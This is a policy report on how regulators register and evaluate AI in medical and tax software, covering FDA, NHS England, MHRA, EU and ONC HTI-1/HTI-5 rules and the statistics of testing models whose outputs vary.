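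The FDA also raises the possibility in the paper that a chatbot might move along the axis during a single conversation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The chatbot could begin with general facts about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the patient to stop taking a drug. The FDA also asks whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to spot a mistake. It points out that advice on seeking care can do harm by sending people to hospital unnecessarily or by keeping them at home when they need help.

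Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

Even so, a tax authority could borrow the basic idea by asking both what a model does in a product and how much tax is at stake when the model is wrong.

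### Why the FDA would evaluate the finished device

The FDA proposes to evaluate the device as it will be set up in practice, not the foundation model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The manufacturer would first run standard tests, then confirm the results with, for example, real patient data or a trial in a live clinic where the software's output does not affect care.

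This approach makes sense because a vendor adds its own instructions, reference material and safeguards to the model it rents, and each of them can change the answers. Two companies could rent the same snapshot and produce one safe product and one dangerous one. The model's high score on a general medical exam would not distinguish the two products. Similarly, in tax software, a model's general bookkeeping ability would not show how well it sorts receipts into Tallybrook's list of categories.

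A finished device may no longer match what the manufacturer tested if the model provider replaces the underlying model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. It also suggests a voluntary device master file, in which a model provider would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own applications.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical, because the FDA has offered this kind of trade before and, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to go through with it. Lenz also thinks the paper skips an earlier step. A manufacturer has to decide what counts as a good enough result before testing a device, and the FDA does not discuss how to do that for software whose output varies.

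### What commenters told the FDA

The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and model providers, supported the idea of the grid in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but argued that neither manufacturers nor reviewers could place a device on it consistently. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It also feared that a small difference in placement could lead to a large difference in regulatory burden, and that companies might then design products to fall just short of a boundary instead of making them safer.

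The Chamber also objected to calling the tests a measure of "competency". It wants manufacturers to show that a device performs particular tasks reliably, such as gathering information from patients or recognising when they need urgent care, without implying that the software is competent in the way a doctor is. Its members may well prefer narrower tests for commercial reasons, but the argument is sound for any register. A score for one defined task is easier to interpret than a general claim of ability, and easier to recheck after an update.

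Groups representing hospitals and other care providers were more concerned with who is accountable for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive when the alternative is for each hospital to run its own tests, but weaker when the maker rents its model from another company, because the maker can test the finished product thoroughly and still not know what data the model learned from.

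Formal guidance on generative devices could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. Until new guidance arrives, generative devices have to go through the existing procedures.

### England's register of note-taking tools

The NHS could not wait for a settled approach to generative AI because its staff were already using it. Digital Health reported that NHS England's chief clinical information officer called the register of note-taking tools a "tactical response" to that use. These tools, officially called ambient voice technology, use speech recognition to turn the consultation into text, and a language model usually writes the summary or letter.

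HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) names the first 19 suppliers, including Microsoft and specialist firms such as Heidi Health and Tortus. Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026) reports a total of 23 by 28 April. The total reached 30 by 8 October.

Besides the signed declaration and demonstration videos, NHS England asks suppliers for a price list, a form explaining how the product connects to electronic patient records, and evidence that they monitor safety once the product is in use. Suppliers must also complete the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a national checklist for health software that covers areas such as clinical safety, data protection and security. None of these requirements is specific to AI.

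The document on model accuracy and bias comes closest to an AI requirement. NHS England also expects suppliers to build in safeguards that keep the generated text within the product's intended use. Without them, a user can give the language model an extra instruction, such as "suggest what might be wrong with this patient", and get an answer the supplier never meant the product to give.

The published criteria set no minimum accuracy and do not require suppliers to name the model or its provider. The application pack, which suppliers download from a procurement website, may go into more detail. Even if it does, officials only check that the submission is complete. A supplier could report that its tool makes errors in 2 per cent of summaries, and nobody at the register would run the tool to see whether the true figure was 10 per cent.

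That work falls to the NHS organisations that buy the tools. The register gives them access to a library of the suppliers' evidence. Patients can see which suppliers are listed, but the library is for NHS buyers. NHS England tells buyers to collect monitoring data independently of the supplier. It also warns that some products may perform poorly with regional accents, speech disorders, or people who speak English as a second language, so a hospital in Newcastle or Bradford could get different results from the one where the supplier gathered its evidence.

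Suppliers have to submit new evidence when they add capabilities, but switching to a new model might not add any. A supplier could replace the model that writes its summaries, keep the same features, and reasonably be unsure whether it had to report the change.

NHS England deals with such updates through contracts. Its *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders signed jointly with the UK device regulator, tells them to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". Each buyer has to negotiate these rights for itself. If listing on the register required suppliers to give notice of a new model, every buyer would get that notice, including small organisations with little bargaining power.

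### When a note-taking tool is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. On 29 July 2026 it published guidance for Great Britain on which note-taking tools it regards as devices. The answer depends on the tool's intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. Using a language model does not in itself make a product a device. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine worked examples, including these:

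| Intended use of the tool | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribe or summarise a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Suggest clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Draft a discharge letter from the consultation and the patient's record | No |
| Offer suggested diagnoses or treatments with the summary | Yes |
| Decide on follow-up tests and order them without a clinician's approval | Yes |
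| Only summarise a consultation, but with advertising that says it guides diagnosis | Yes |

The first and last tools in the table can be identical, in which case only the advertising makes one of them a device. However, a manufacturer that promotes a feature for suggesting diagnoses cannot escape the rules by adding a disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis.

The risk class then determines who checks the device. A tool that provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a particular disease, is in class IIa, and an independent approved body must certify it. Other software that qualifies as a device is generally in class I, where the manufacturer declares compliance itself.

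In September 2026 the procurement notice on NHS England's register still required suppliers to hold class 1 device status, although the MHRA had decided that a tool which only transcribes and summarises is not a device. NHS England's updated guidance asks for registration only "as applicable", and *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the requirement in the same way. A supplier of a simple summarising tool could reasonably be unsure which version to follow.

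The difference matters because device law imposes duties that the register does not replace. A device manufacturer must monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The maker of a tool that is not a device must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard, but does not have these duties.

techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the clarity on behalf of technology companies. Doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, because the approach relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that they have no training to assess. The RCP, the Royal College of Physicians, objected that similar technologies could face different rules because of their marketing rather than the way they work in practice.

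The RCP's objection is stronger when a supplier rents its model. Suppose a supplier sells a tool that only summarises, and the model provider then releases a new version that tends to add a likely diagnosis at the end. The supplier's advertising has not changed, and the MHRA says that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose. It also expects them to reconsider whether the device rules apply whenever they change the product, but a supplier can do so only if it notices that the model has changed.

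### EU device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so the MHRA's classification is not decisive there. The regulation, which has applied in the EU since May 2021, is stricter about software. It puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation known as a notified body has to assess it.

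The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body to assess it. Class I software that the manufacturer certifies itself therefore does not normally become high-risk by this route. A manufacturer covered by both laws can combine the paperwork, and the same notified body can check compliance with both.

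The Act's most useful requirement for embedded models is the technical file. Where relevant, the manufacturer must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and explain how it used, integrated or modified them. A vendor of diagnostic software built on a rented model would have to document that model, which is more than HMRC or the published criteria of the NHS register require.

Manufacturers do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028 at the latest. A month later the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices.

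The technical file is for notified bodies and authorities, not the public. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but it covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices go into a separate EU database, Eudamed, under the device rules.

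## What happened when US health-record certification required AI disclosure?

From January 2025, companies that sold certified health-record software in the US had to give hospitals 31 items of information about every predictive tool they supplied, such as its training data and how well it worked. In October 2026, the federal office that runs the certification decided to end the requirement from 28 December. It had found no public evidence that anyone was using the information, and vendors had complained about the work of providing it. A large majority of public comments opposed the change.

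### Why a voluntary certificate covers most hospitals

No law requires vendors to certify their health-record software. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule that contains the repeal, still describes the certification programme as voluntary. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department.

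Customers push vendors to get certified. Hospitals and many doctors must use certified software to take part in Medicare programmes that affect what they are paid, so few would buy a record system without a certificate. ONC's proposal for the repeal (Federal Register, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of physicians reported having a certified system.

Medicare's rules refer to a core set of functions that a certified record system must have, and ONC added its new decision-support requirements to that core, so a large vendor could not leave them out of its certificate. But the rule did not require vendors to supply predictive tools (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and a vendor could avoid much of the work by supplying none.

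The certificate applied to the record software, not to the tools inside it. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) drew this distinction when the office first proposed the requirements. If the software included an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, certification could establish that the record system had a place to describe the alert and report its accuracy, but not that the alert detected sepsis well.

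### The 31 source attributes

The requirement came from a rule called HTI-1, which ONC proposed in April 2023 and finalized in January 2024. Vendors had until the end of 2024 to comply.

HTI-1 covered decision-support tools whose models "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This included a score that estimates sepsis risk from patterns in earlier admissions, but not a fixed rule such as an alert when a patient's temperature passes 39°C. Large language models probably counted too if a certified vendor supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. The definition was therefore wider than that in HMRC's guidance for tax software, which covers only generative AI.

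For each predictive tool, the vendor had to supply 31 "source attributes". They fall into roughly seven groups:

| Group | What the vendor had to describe | Entry for an invented sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and output | Developer, source of funding, and what the tool produces | Built and paid for by the vendor; gives a risk score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | Intended use, users and patients | Prompts ward nurses to check adults for sepsis |
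| Limits | Uses to avoid, and known risks | Not for children or intensive care |
| Training data | What the tool learned from, and how relevant that is to its intended patients | 500,000 admissions to three city hospitals |
| Validation | Any testing on data from elsewhere, and who did it | A university tested it at two other hospitals |
| Performance | Measured accuracy and fairness | Flags 80 of every 100 sepsis cases; three in four alerts are false |
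| Maintenance | Monitoring and updates | The vendor checks accuracy twice a year |

A children's hospital could reject this alert based on one entry. A rural hospital might want to test it locally first, because the training data came from cities. The performance figures would also help a hospital plan its staffing. For every 100 patients with sepsis, nurses would answer 320 alerts, 240 of them false, and the tool would miss 20 patients.

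ONC called the set of attributes an AI "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label in a comment letter. Before HTI-1, certified software had to show some facts about ordinary decision aids, including a bibliographic citation, the developer, the source of funding and the release date, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). HTI-1 also expanded that list, for instance to include whether a decision aid used particular demographic data.

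HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, take steps to reduce those risks and have policies for handling the data involved. After certification, vendors had to keep their risk management and source attributes up to date.

Vendors had to describe the source attributes to the software's users in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. Hospitals could give all their clinical users access, and ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" The public got only a summary of each vendor's risk management. A hospital choosing between two record systems had to ask each vendor for the source attributes of its sepsis alert, because ONC's public list of certified products did not include them.

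### When another company made the tool

A certified vendor's duties depended on whether it supplied a tool to the hospital, regardless of who had built the tool. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* guide, a vendor counted as supplying a tool if it had "explicitly offered or provided" customers the technical capability to use the tool as part of the certified product.

Suppose a start-up builds a sepsis alert. If a record vendor offers the alert as part of its certified product, the vendor must supply all the attributes and manage the risks, as it would for its own software. If a hospital buys the alert directly from the start-up, the record vendor only has to provide fields in which the hospital can enter the attributes itself. The certification scheme places no duty on the start-up, so whoever needs the information has to persuade the start-up to provide it.

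The disclosure requirement also applied to embedded models. A record vendor might rent a foundation model to read doctors' notes and suggest follow-up tests. Because the vendor supplied the tool, it had to describe the training data, even though the model provider had chosen that data and might not want to discuss it. HTI-1 did not require the model provider to help.

Vendors could enter "not available" for some attributes, chiefly those about testing on outside data, but not for the description of the training data. A vendor could therefore disclose that its alert had not been tried at another hospital, which is useful for a buyer to know.

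The rules were looser for tools that hospitals obtained elsewhere. ONC had proposed requiring the software to indicate clearly when attributes from other parties were unavailable, but it dropped that requirement from the final version, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. An empty field could therefore mean either that the tool's developer had refused to provide the information or that nobody at the hospital had asked for it.

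### Who used the information?

There is little evidence on how well the requirement worked. When it proposed the repeal, ONC gave no figures on how many vendors had complied or how complete their entries were. It said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also knew of no public evidence that the requirement had benefited patients, for example by leading a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on its own data.

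ONC based its explanation on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records. The letter asked for deregulation, and ONC cited it for the claim that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes while caring for patients. The claim is plausible, but the association's members were paying for the disclosure, and the letter was part of their case against it.

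Elsewhere in the same Federal Register document, ONC gave better evidence for removing a requirement about merging medical records from different providers. It argued that clinicians already used the feature so widely that vendors would keep it anyway, and cited 2024 test results from three large vendors. Customers of one of them, Epic, had reconciled 66 million medications. ONC gave no comparable count for source attributes.

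Some hospitals seem to have used the attributes when choosing tools. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for academic medical centres, includes them in its checklist for new clinical AI. It also reports that the requirement led several major centres to adopt model cards in their own AI governance. The guide is not a strong source, because it says hospitals must supply the attributes for tools they build themselves, when the certification rules applied to vendors. Still, it describes the kind of use for which ONC had no evidence.

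### The proposal to repeal the requirement

ONC published its HTI-5 proposal on 29 December 2025. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on decision support.

One argument for the repeal was that the expected benefits had not appeared. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals would compare tools and choose more sensitive ones. By December 2025, ONC had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI, and it concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to them.

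ONC also accepted the vendors' complaint that the rules were uneven. A certified vendor had to document its sepsis alert and manage the risks, while a technology company selling a similar alert directly to hospitals did not. The EHR Association had called this "simply unacceptable". ONC said it had tried to encourage similar requirements elsewhere in government, but acknowledged that its legal powers were too limited to treat similar products alike.

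There was also a political argument for repeal, which did not depend on whether anyone had read the attributes. When ONC issued HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on safe AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review rules that held back American leadership in AI. ONC said it had proposed the attributes six months before the Biden order on AI, but accepted that many of its aims matched the order's.

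Finally, ONC argued that the requirements were a burden that slowed innovation. One of its examples was more about poor drafting than about disclosure. HTI-1 required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item in a national set of health data, including items these tools were unlikely to need, such as phone numbers. ONC could fix this by shortening the list, as it proposed, without also removing the source attributes.

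The proposal went further than undoing HTI-1, because it would remove the requirements for all source attributes, including those for decision aids based on fixed rules. Vendors had been providing some of these attributes before HTI-1 existed. Certified software would still have to let hospitals switch on predictive tools, but vendors would no longer have to provide source attributes for the tools they supplied.

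### The final rule

The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicative requirements but disagreed with dropping the model cards, according to TechTarget. Its position is somewhat important because hospitals were the main intended beneficiaries.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay critical of the repeal, reports that a large majority of the comments opposed removing the model cards. Some commenters argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software, oversee AI and manage patient safety, not bedside clinicians.

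ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had retreated from much of the wider plan (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). The final rule removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had proposed to abolish, but removed the source attributes and the risk-management duty as proposed.

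According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care, though it acknowledged that transparency had value.

The FDA covers only the tools that are legally medical devices. The discrimination rule covers more tools, but ONC had promoted the source attributes partly as a way to help clinicians comply with it. Hospitals will still have to avoid using decision tools in a discriminatory way, but their vendors no longer have to tell them how a tool performs for different groups of patients.

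The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers all 14 removed criteria and the seven revised ones, so it cannot be used as the cost of AI disclosure. It is the present value of an estimated $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing indefinitely. ONC discounted future savings at 7 per cent a year, and dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion. The total also cannot fairly be compared with the $3 billion that ONC once expected from better sepsis tools, which was an upper estimate over ten years for a single use.

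The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms and did not mention model cards. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, and until then vendors of certified software must still give hospitals the information. Three amendments elsewhere in the rule take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the federal audit office.

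### Does low use show that disclosure is useless?

ONC had no public evidence that anyone used the attributes, and concluded that they were not valuable. But use would not normally leave a public trace. A hospital committee that rejects a sepsis alert after reading about its training data has little reason to announce its decision, and the evidence would be in private minutes or correspondence with the vendor.

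Hospitals had also had the information for less than a year when ONC proposed abolishing the requirement to disclose it. A hospital that was content with the sepsis alert it installed in 2022 may not have had a decision to make about it in 2025.

Counting how often clinicians open the descriptions can also understate their use, because a committee may review the tools for the whole hospital. If a hospital has 3,000 clinicians and 20 predictive tools, and a committee reads each tool's description once a year, that makes 20 readings a year, or one for every 150 clinicians. Use would look negligible even though the hospital had reviewed all its tools.

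However, the argument about committees does not fully answer ONC's statement, which covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. If committees relied heavily on the attributes, some should be able to name a tool they rejected or restricted because of what they read. A few documented cases would have been better evidence than a large majority of comments. Supporting the requirement cost hospitals little because vendors paid for it, so hospitals' support does not show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

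The way HTI-1 presented the information may also have discouraged its use, even among buyers who valued disclosure and wanted to compare products. The descriptions were inside the product, where people who had already bought it could most easily see them. Vendors wrote the descriptions, and each could report accuracy on different patients. An alert reported to catch 80 per cent of sepsis cases in one hospital might be better or worse than a rival reported to catch 85 per cent in another. For tools made by other companies, the fields could be empty.

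A public register with a few comparable entries for each tool might have attracted more readers, but HTI-1 did not include one. The case is evidence against the idea that giving busy clinicians long technical descriptions will lead to better tools. It provides much less evidence about disclosure to purchasing teams, and almost none about disclosure to an authority, because ONC did not collect and review the attributes itself.

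Nonalgorithmic describes a contrasting case in which a government agency did check. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the approval rate to 84 per cent. A vendor's description written before launch could not have included these results.

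ONC's strongest argument was that the rules were uneven, but this does not show that disclosure is useless. If two companies sell similar sepsis alerts and only one has to explain its product, the government can make the rules fairer by requiring both to do so or neither. ONC only had the power to remove the requirement. Any authority that attaches AI disclosure to a register will face a similar complaint if vendors can sell the same tool without being on the register.

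After 28 December, hospitals that want the information will have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital group may well succeed, but a small rural hospital is less likely to, though it may have the most reason to ask whether a tool trained on city patients will work on rural ones.

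## Can a register demand useful evaluation results when outputs vary?

A register can demand useful evaluation results for software whose outputs vary, but it has to require an estimated error rate on a defined task, not just a pass on a handful of set scenarios. Estimating a low error rate takes hundreds or thousands of test cases, and someone has to establish the correct answer to each one. It is harder still to show that the model the vendor tested is the one its customers now use.

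The set scenarios in HMRC's and the IRS's admission tests suit fixed rules, because a program that applies a 20 per cent rate correctly to one return will do so on the next return of the same kind. A model may label one restaurant bill correctly and get the next one wrong. If Tallybrook's model mislabelled one receipt in ten, it would still label all the receipts in a six-receipt test correctly 53 per cent of the time, so the authority would learn very little from such a test.

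### How many receipts would a test need?

Suppose Tallybrook's vendor takes a random sample of customers' receipts, asks accountants for the correct category of each, and finds that the model made no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of labelling all n independent receipts correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make a sample without mistakes even less likely. The bound is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

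To show an error rate below 1 per cent, the vendor therefore needs 299 receipts without a mistake, and to show a rate below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. These numbers apply to the average error rate across all receipts. If an authority wanted a rate below 1 per cent in each of ten categories, the vendor would need 299 receipts without a mistake in every category.

Requiring a perfect score on 299 receipts would often reject good products. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would make at least one mistake and fail 78 per cent of the time. The authority could instead use a larger test and tolerate a few errors. If it allowed one mistake, for example, the vendor would need 473 receipts to support the same claim.

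The authority also has to decide whether to measure errors per receipt or per return. At an error rate of 1 per cent per receipt, a business with 200 receipts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrong label in its accounts.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a vendor might want to test it several times on each receipt. Counting every run as a separate test case would overstate the size of the test, because repeated runs add less information than new receipts do. A model that misreads a faded bill once will probably misread it again. Statisticians measure how similar the runs are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the next and 1 if every run of a receipt gives the same result. Running each of n receipts m times is equivalent to testing about nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases.

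If the vendor runs 100 receipts ten times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide as much information as 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent receipts. Running the same receipts more times could not raise that total above 200. Repeated runs are still a good way to measure how often customers would get inconsistent labels for the same receipt.

Published scores can misstate how consistently a model succeeds. *TaxBench*, the vendor Rivet's test of models on tax work, lists GPT 5.5 at 79.3 per cent for one attempt at tax knowledge questions and 31.3 per cent for five successes in a row. The second figure is almost exactly the first raised to the fifth power, so Rivet appears to have calculated it by assuming that attempts are independent. If the model failed exactly the same questions on every attempt, the figure for five successes would also be 79.3 per cent.

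Comparing two versions of a model takes even more cases. Suppose the error rate rises from 2 per cent to 3 per cent after an update, which means half as many mistakes again. The vendor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If it tests each version on separate receipts, the standard formula gives:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 receipts per version

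The vendor can test fewer receipts by giving both versions the same ones and counting only those that exactly one version labels correctly. If the update broke 1.5 per cent of labels and fixed 0.5 per cent, about 1,600 receipts would be enough. With either method, a small vendor would struggle to test every minor update, and a register that required it would mostly collect results too imprecise to use.

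### How well do AI models do tax work?

In July 2025 leading models could not reliably calculate even a simple US tax return. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models complete data for 51 invented taxpayers and compared the main lines of each return with the output of a conventional tax engine. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every line right in 32 per cent of attempts. Each model tried each return four times at a given setting, and scores fell as more of those attempts had to be correct.

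Models have improved a great deal since then, although their results still depend on the method they use. In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues reported in *Law and Order* that GPT-6 calculated 38 per cent of tax-year-2025 returns perfectly on its own and 66 per cent with web search. It did best when it wrote a program to do the calculations. The researchers had the model translate tax forms and instructions into code, ran the code on one set of returns, and sent back any formula that gave a wrong figure for repair. They then froze the program and tested it on a separate set of returns, all of which it calculated correctly.

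This result suggests a good way to use AI in listed software, because the frozen program gives the same answer every time and the vendor can inspect it before release like any other code. But it could not easily replace Tallybrook's receipt model, because receipt wording varies too much to capture in a form's instructions.

A perfect score does not rule out errors. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages for the frozen programs in tax year 2025 are consistent with a set of 40. With all 40 correct, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is 7.2 per cent of returns. The test set also exercised only about 73 per cent of the program's branches, the alternative paths it follows for different taxpayers, so a mistake in an untested branch would not have affected the score.

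One mistake in a program can also make many returns wrong. For tax year 2024, a program that GPT-5.5 wrote by the same method got 91 per cent of individual figures right but only 35 per cent of whole returns, mainly because its formula for the refund was wrong.

Other tests more closely resemble the work of an accountant, who rarely receives complete information. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, from a research group at Columbia University, withholds some facts in each of its 55 cases, so the model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with every checked field correct in 64 per cent of filings. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average, which would matter to a taxpayer with large hospital bills.

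Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests corporate tax research with 193 questions that may require a model to find the relevant law, apply it and cite its sources. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score in September 2026, 77.64 per cent with partial credit, but met every requirement on only 49.22 per cent of questions. On Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), an archived test of tax question answering, the top score was 80.38 per cent.

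None of these tests includes sorting receipts for a small business, so the authority would learn little about Tallybrook from a high score on any of them.

### What a usable result would state

An authority could ask for a short statement with the same entries from every vendor. For Tallybrook's receipt model, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

| Entry | Tallybrook's statement |
|---|---|
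| Task | Put each photographed receipt into one of ten categories |
| Test cases | 3,000 receipts from January to March, chosen at random, with one from each customer |
| Correct answers | Two accountants label each receipt separately; a third settles disagreements |
| Model | Name of the model provider, dated snapshot and settings |
| Instructions and tools | Version 12 of the vendor's instructions; no web search |
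| Errors | 45 wrong, or 1.5 per cent (95 per cent interval: 1.1 to 2.0 per cent) |
| Severity | 30 errors lowered the customer's tax and 15 raised it; the largest changed it by £140 |
| Human review | Figures are for the model alone; in a trial, users corrected 12 of the 45 errors |

The register needs a separate entry for the source of the correct answers, because experts and reference programs make mistakes too. Han and colleagues compared 50 formulas written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference implementation and found that seven gave different results for some taxpayers. The model was wrong in six cases and the reference in the seventh, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 specified in the official instructions. Two accountants may also reasonably disagree about whether a dinner receipt was for staff travel or client entertainment. If they disagree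 on 5 per cent of receipts, a claimed error rate of 0.1 per cent means little unless the vendor explains how it settled those cases.

Instructions and tools belong in the statement because they can change a score as much as the choice of model. Web search raised GPT-6's score from 38 to 66 per cent. DAPLab found that access to official tax documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect filings by 7.3 percentage points. If Tallybrook's vendor tested the model with web search and then switched the search off to save money, the result would apply to a version of the product that nobody uses.

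A simple count of errors also doesn't show how serious they are. In one case Bock and colleagues tested, a model calculated tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792 because it applied percentages rather than looking up the amount in the official table, and the return was counted as wrong. Accepting differences of up to $5 a line raised the best model's score from 32 to 52 per cent. A tax authority might care little about such a small discrepancy, but it would want to know whether larger errors usually favour the taxpayer.

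Human review is the easiest entry to exaggerate. A trial in which accountants carefully check every label does not show how many mistakes a hurried shop owner will catch. The vendor should therefore report the model's errors first, and then which of them ordinary users corrected. Otherwise, the vendor could present a poor model as a safe product by assuming that somebody will notice its mistakes.

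### Secret tests and what they cost

If the authority publishes its test cases, scores may rise without the product getting better. The model may have learned the cases from its training data, which often includes large parts of the public internet. The vendor may also adjust the model's instructions until it gets those particular receipts right. This need not be dishonest, since a developer who sees that the model mislabelled a ferry ticket will naturally add a line about ferry tickets.

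Unlimited retries make the problem worse, even if the vendor receives new cases each time. A model that mislabels exactly 1 per cent of receipts has about a 5 per cent chance of labelling 299 correctly in a row. With 20 attempts on fresh samples, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. The IRS can let vendors repeat its scenarios until no errors remain because it wants them to fix their programs. To estimate an error rate, the authority would need to limit the attempts or require vendors to report all of them.

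Han and colleagues reduced the risk of tuning to the test by using one set of returns for repairs and another for the final score. However, the original TaxCalcBench cases had been public since July 2025, so newer models may still have been trained on some of them. Vals AI reduces that risk by keeping 193 of its 391 expert-written questions private for scoring. It publishes five and licenses the other 193 for practice. A tax authority could similarly give vendors one set of receipts for practice and keep another private for the official test.

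Keeping a test set secret is expensive, mainly because people have to produce the answers. If two accountants each spend two minutes on a receipt, labelling 2,995 receipts takes about 200 hours, and the authority has to pay for this again whenever it replaces the set. Running the model costs much less for a short task like sorting a receipt, but longer tasks can cost more. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.18 per question on Tax Agent Bench, and at that rate one pass through the 193 private questions costs about $2,500.

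Using a secret test can also expose it, because the vendor or the model provider could keep a copy of any receipt the authority submits to Tallybrook. The authority could limit this by contract, mix test receipts with ordinary traffic, or retire each receipt after use. Retiring receipts makes results harder to compare, because a fall in score from 98 to 97 per cent may mean either that the product got worse or that this year's receipts are harder. Reusing some receipts in consecutive years would help to distinguish the two, but it would expose those receipts for longer.

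Vendors could also fairly complain that they cannot challenge a wrong answer in a test they are not allowed to see. An independent body that holds the test cases and hears appeals could deal with this, but the authority or the vendors would have to fund it.

### The FDA's idea of a competency assessment

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper has the most detailed official ideas on how to test software with open-ended outputs. A generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for conventional testing of a representative sample, according to Eglovitch's account of the paper. The FDA therefore suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors are trained and examined. It calls the standard tests of the finished device "benchmarking" and the follow-up in real or realistic care "clinical confirmation".

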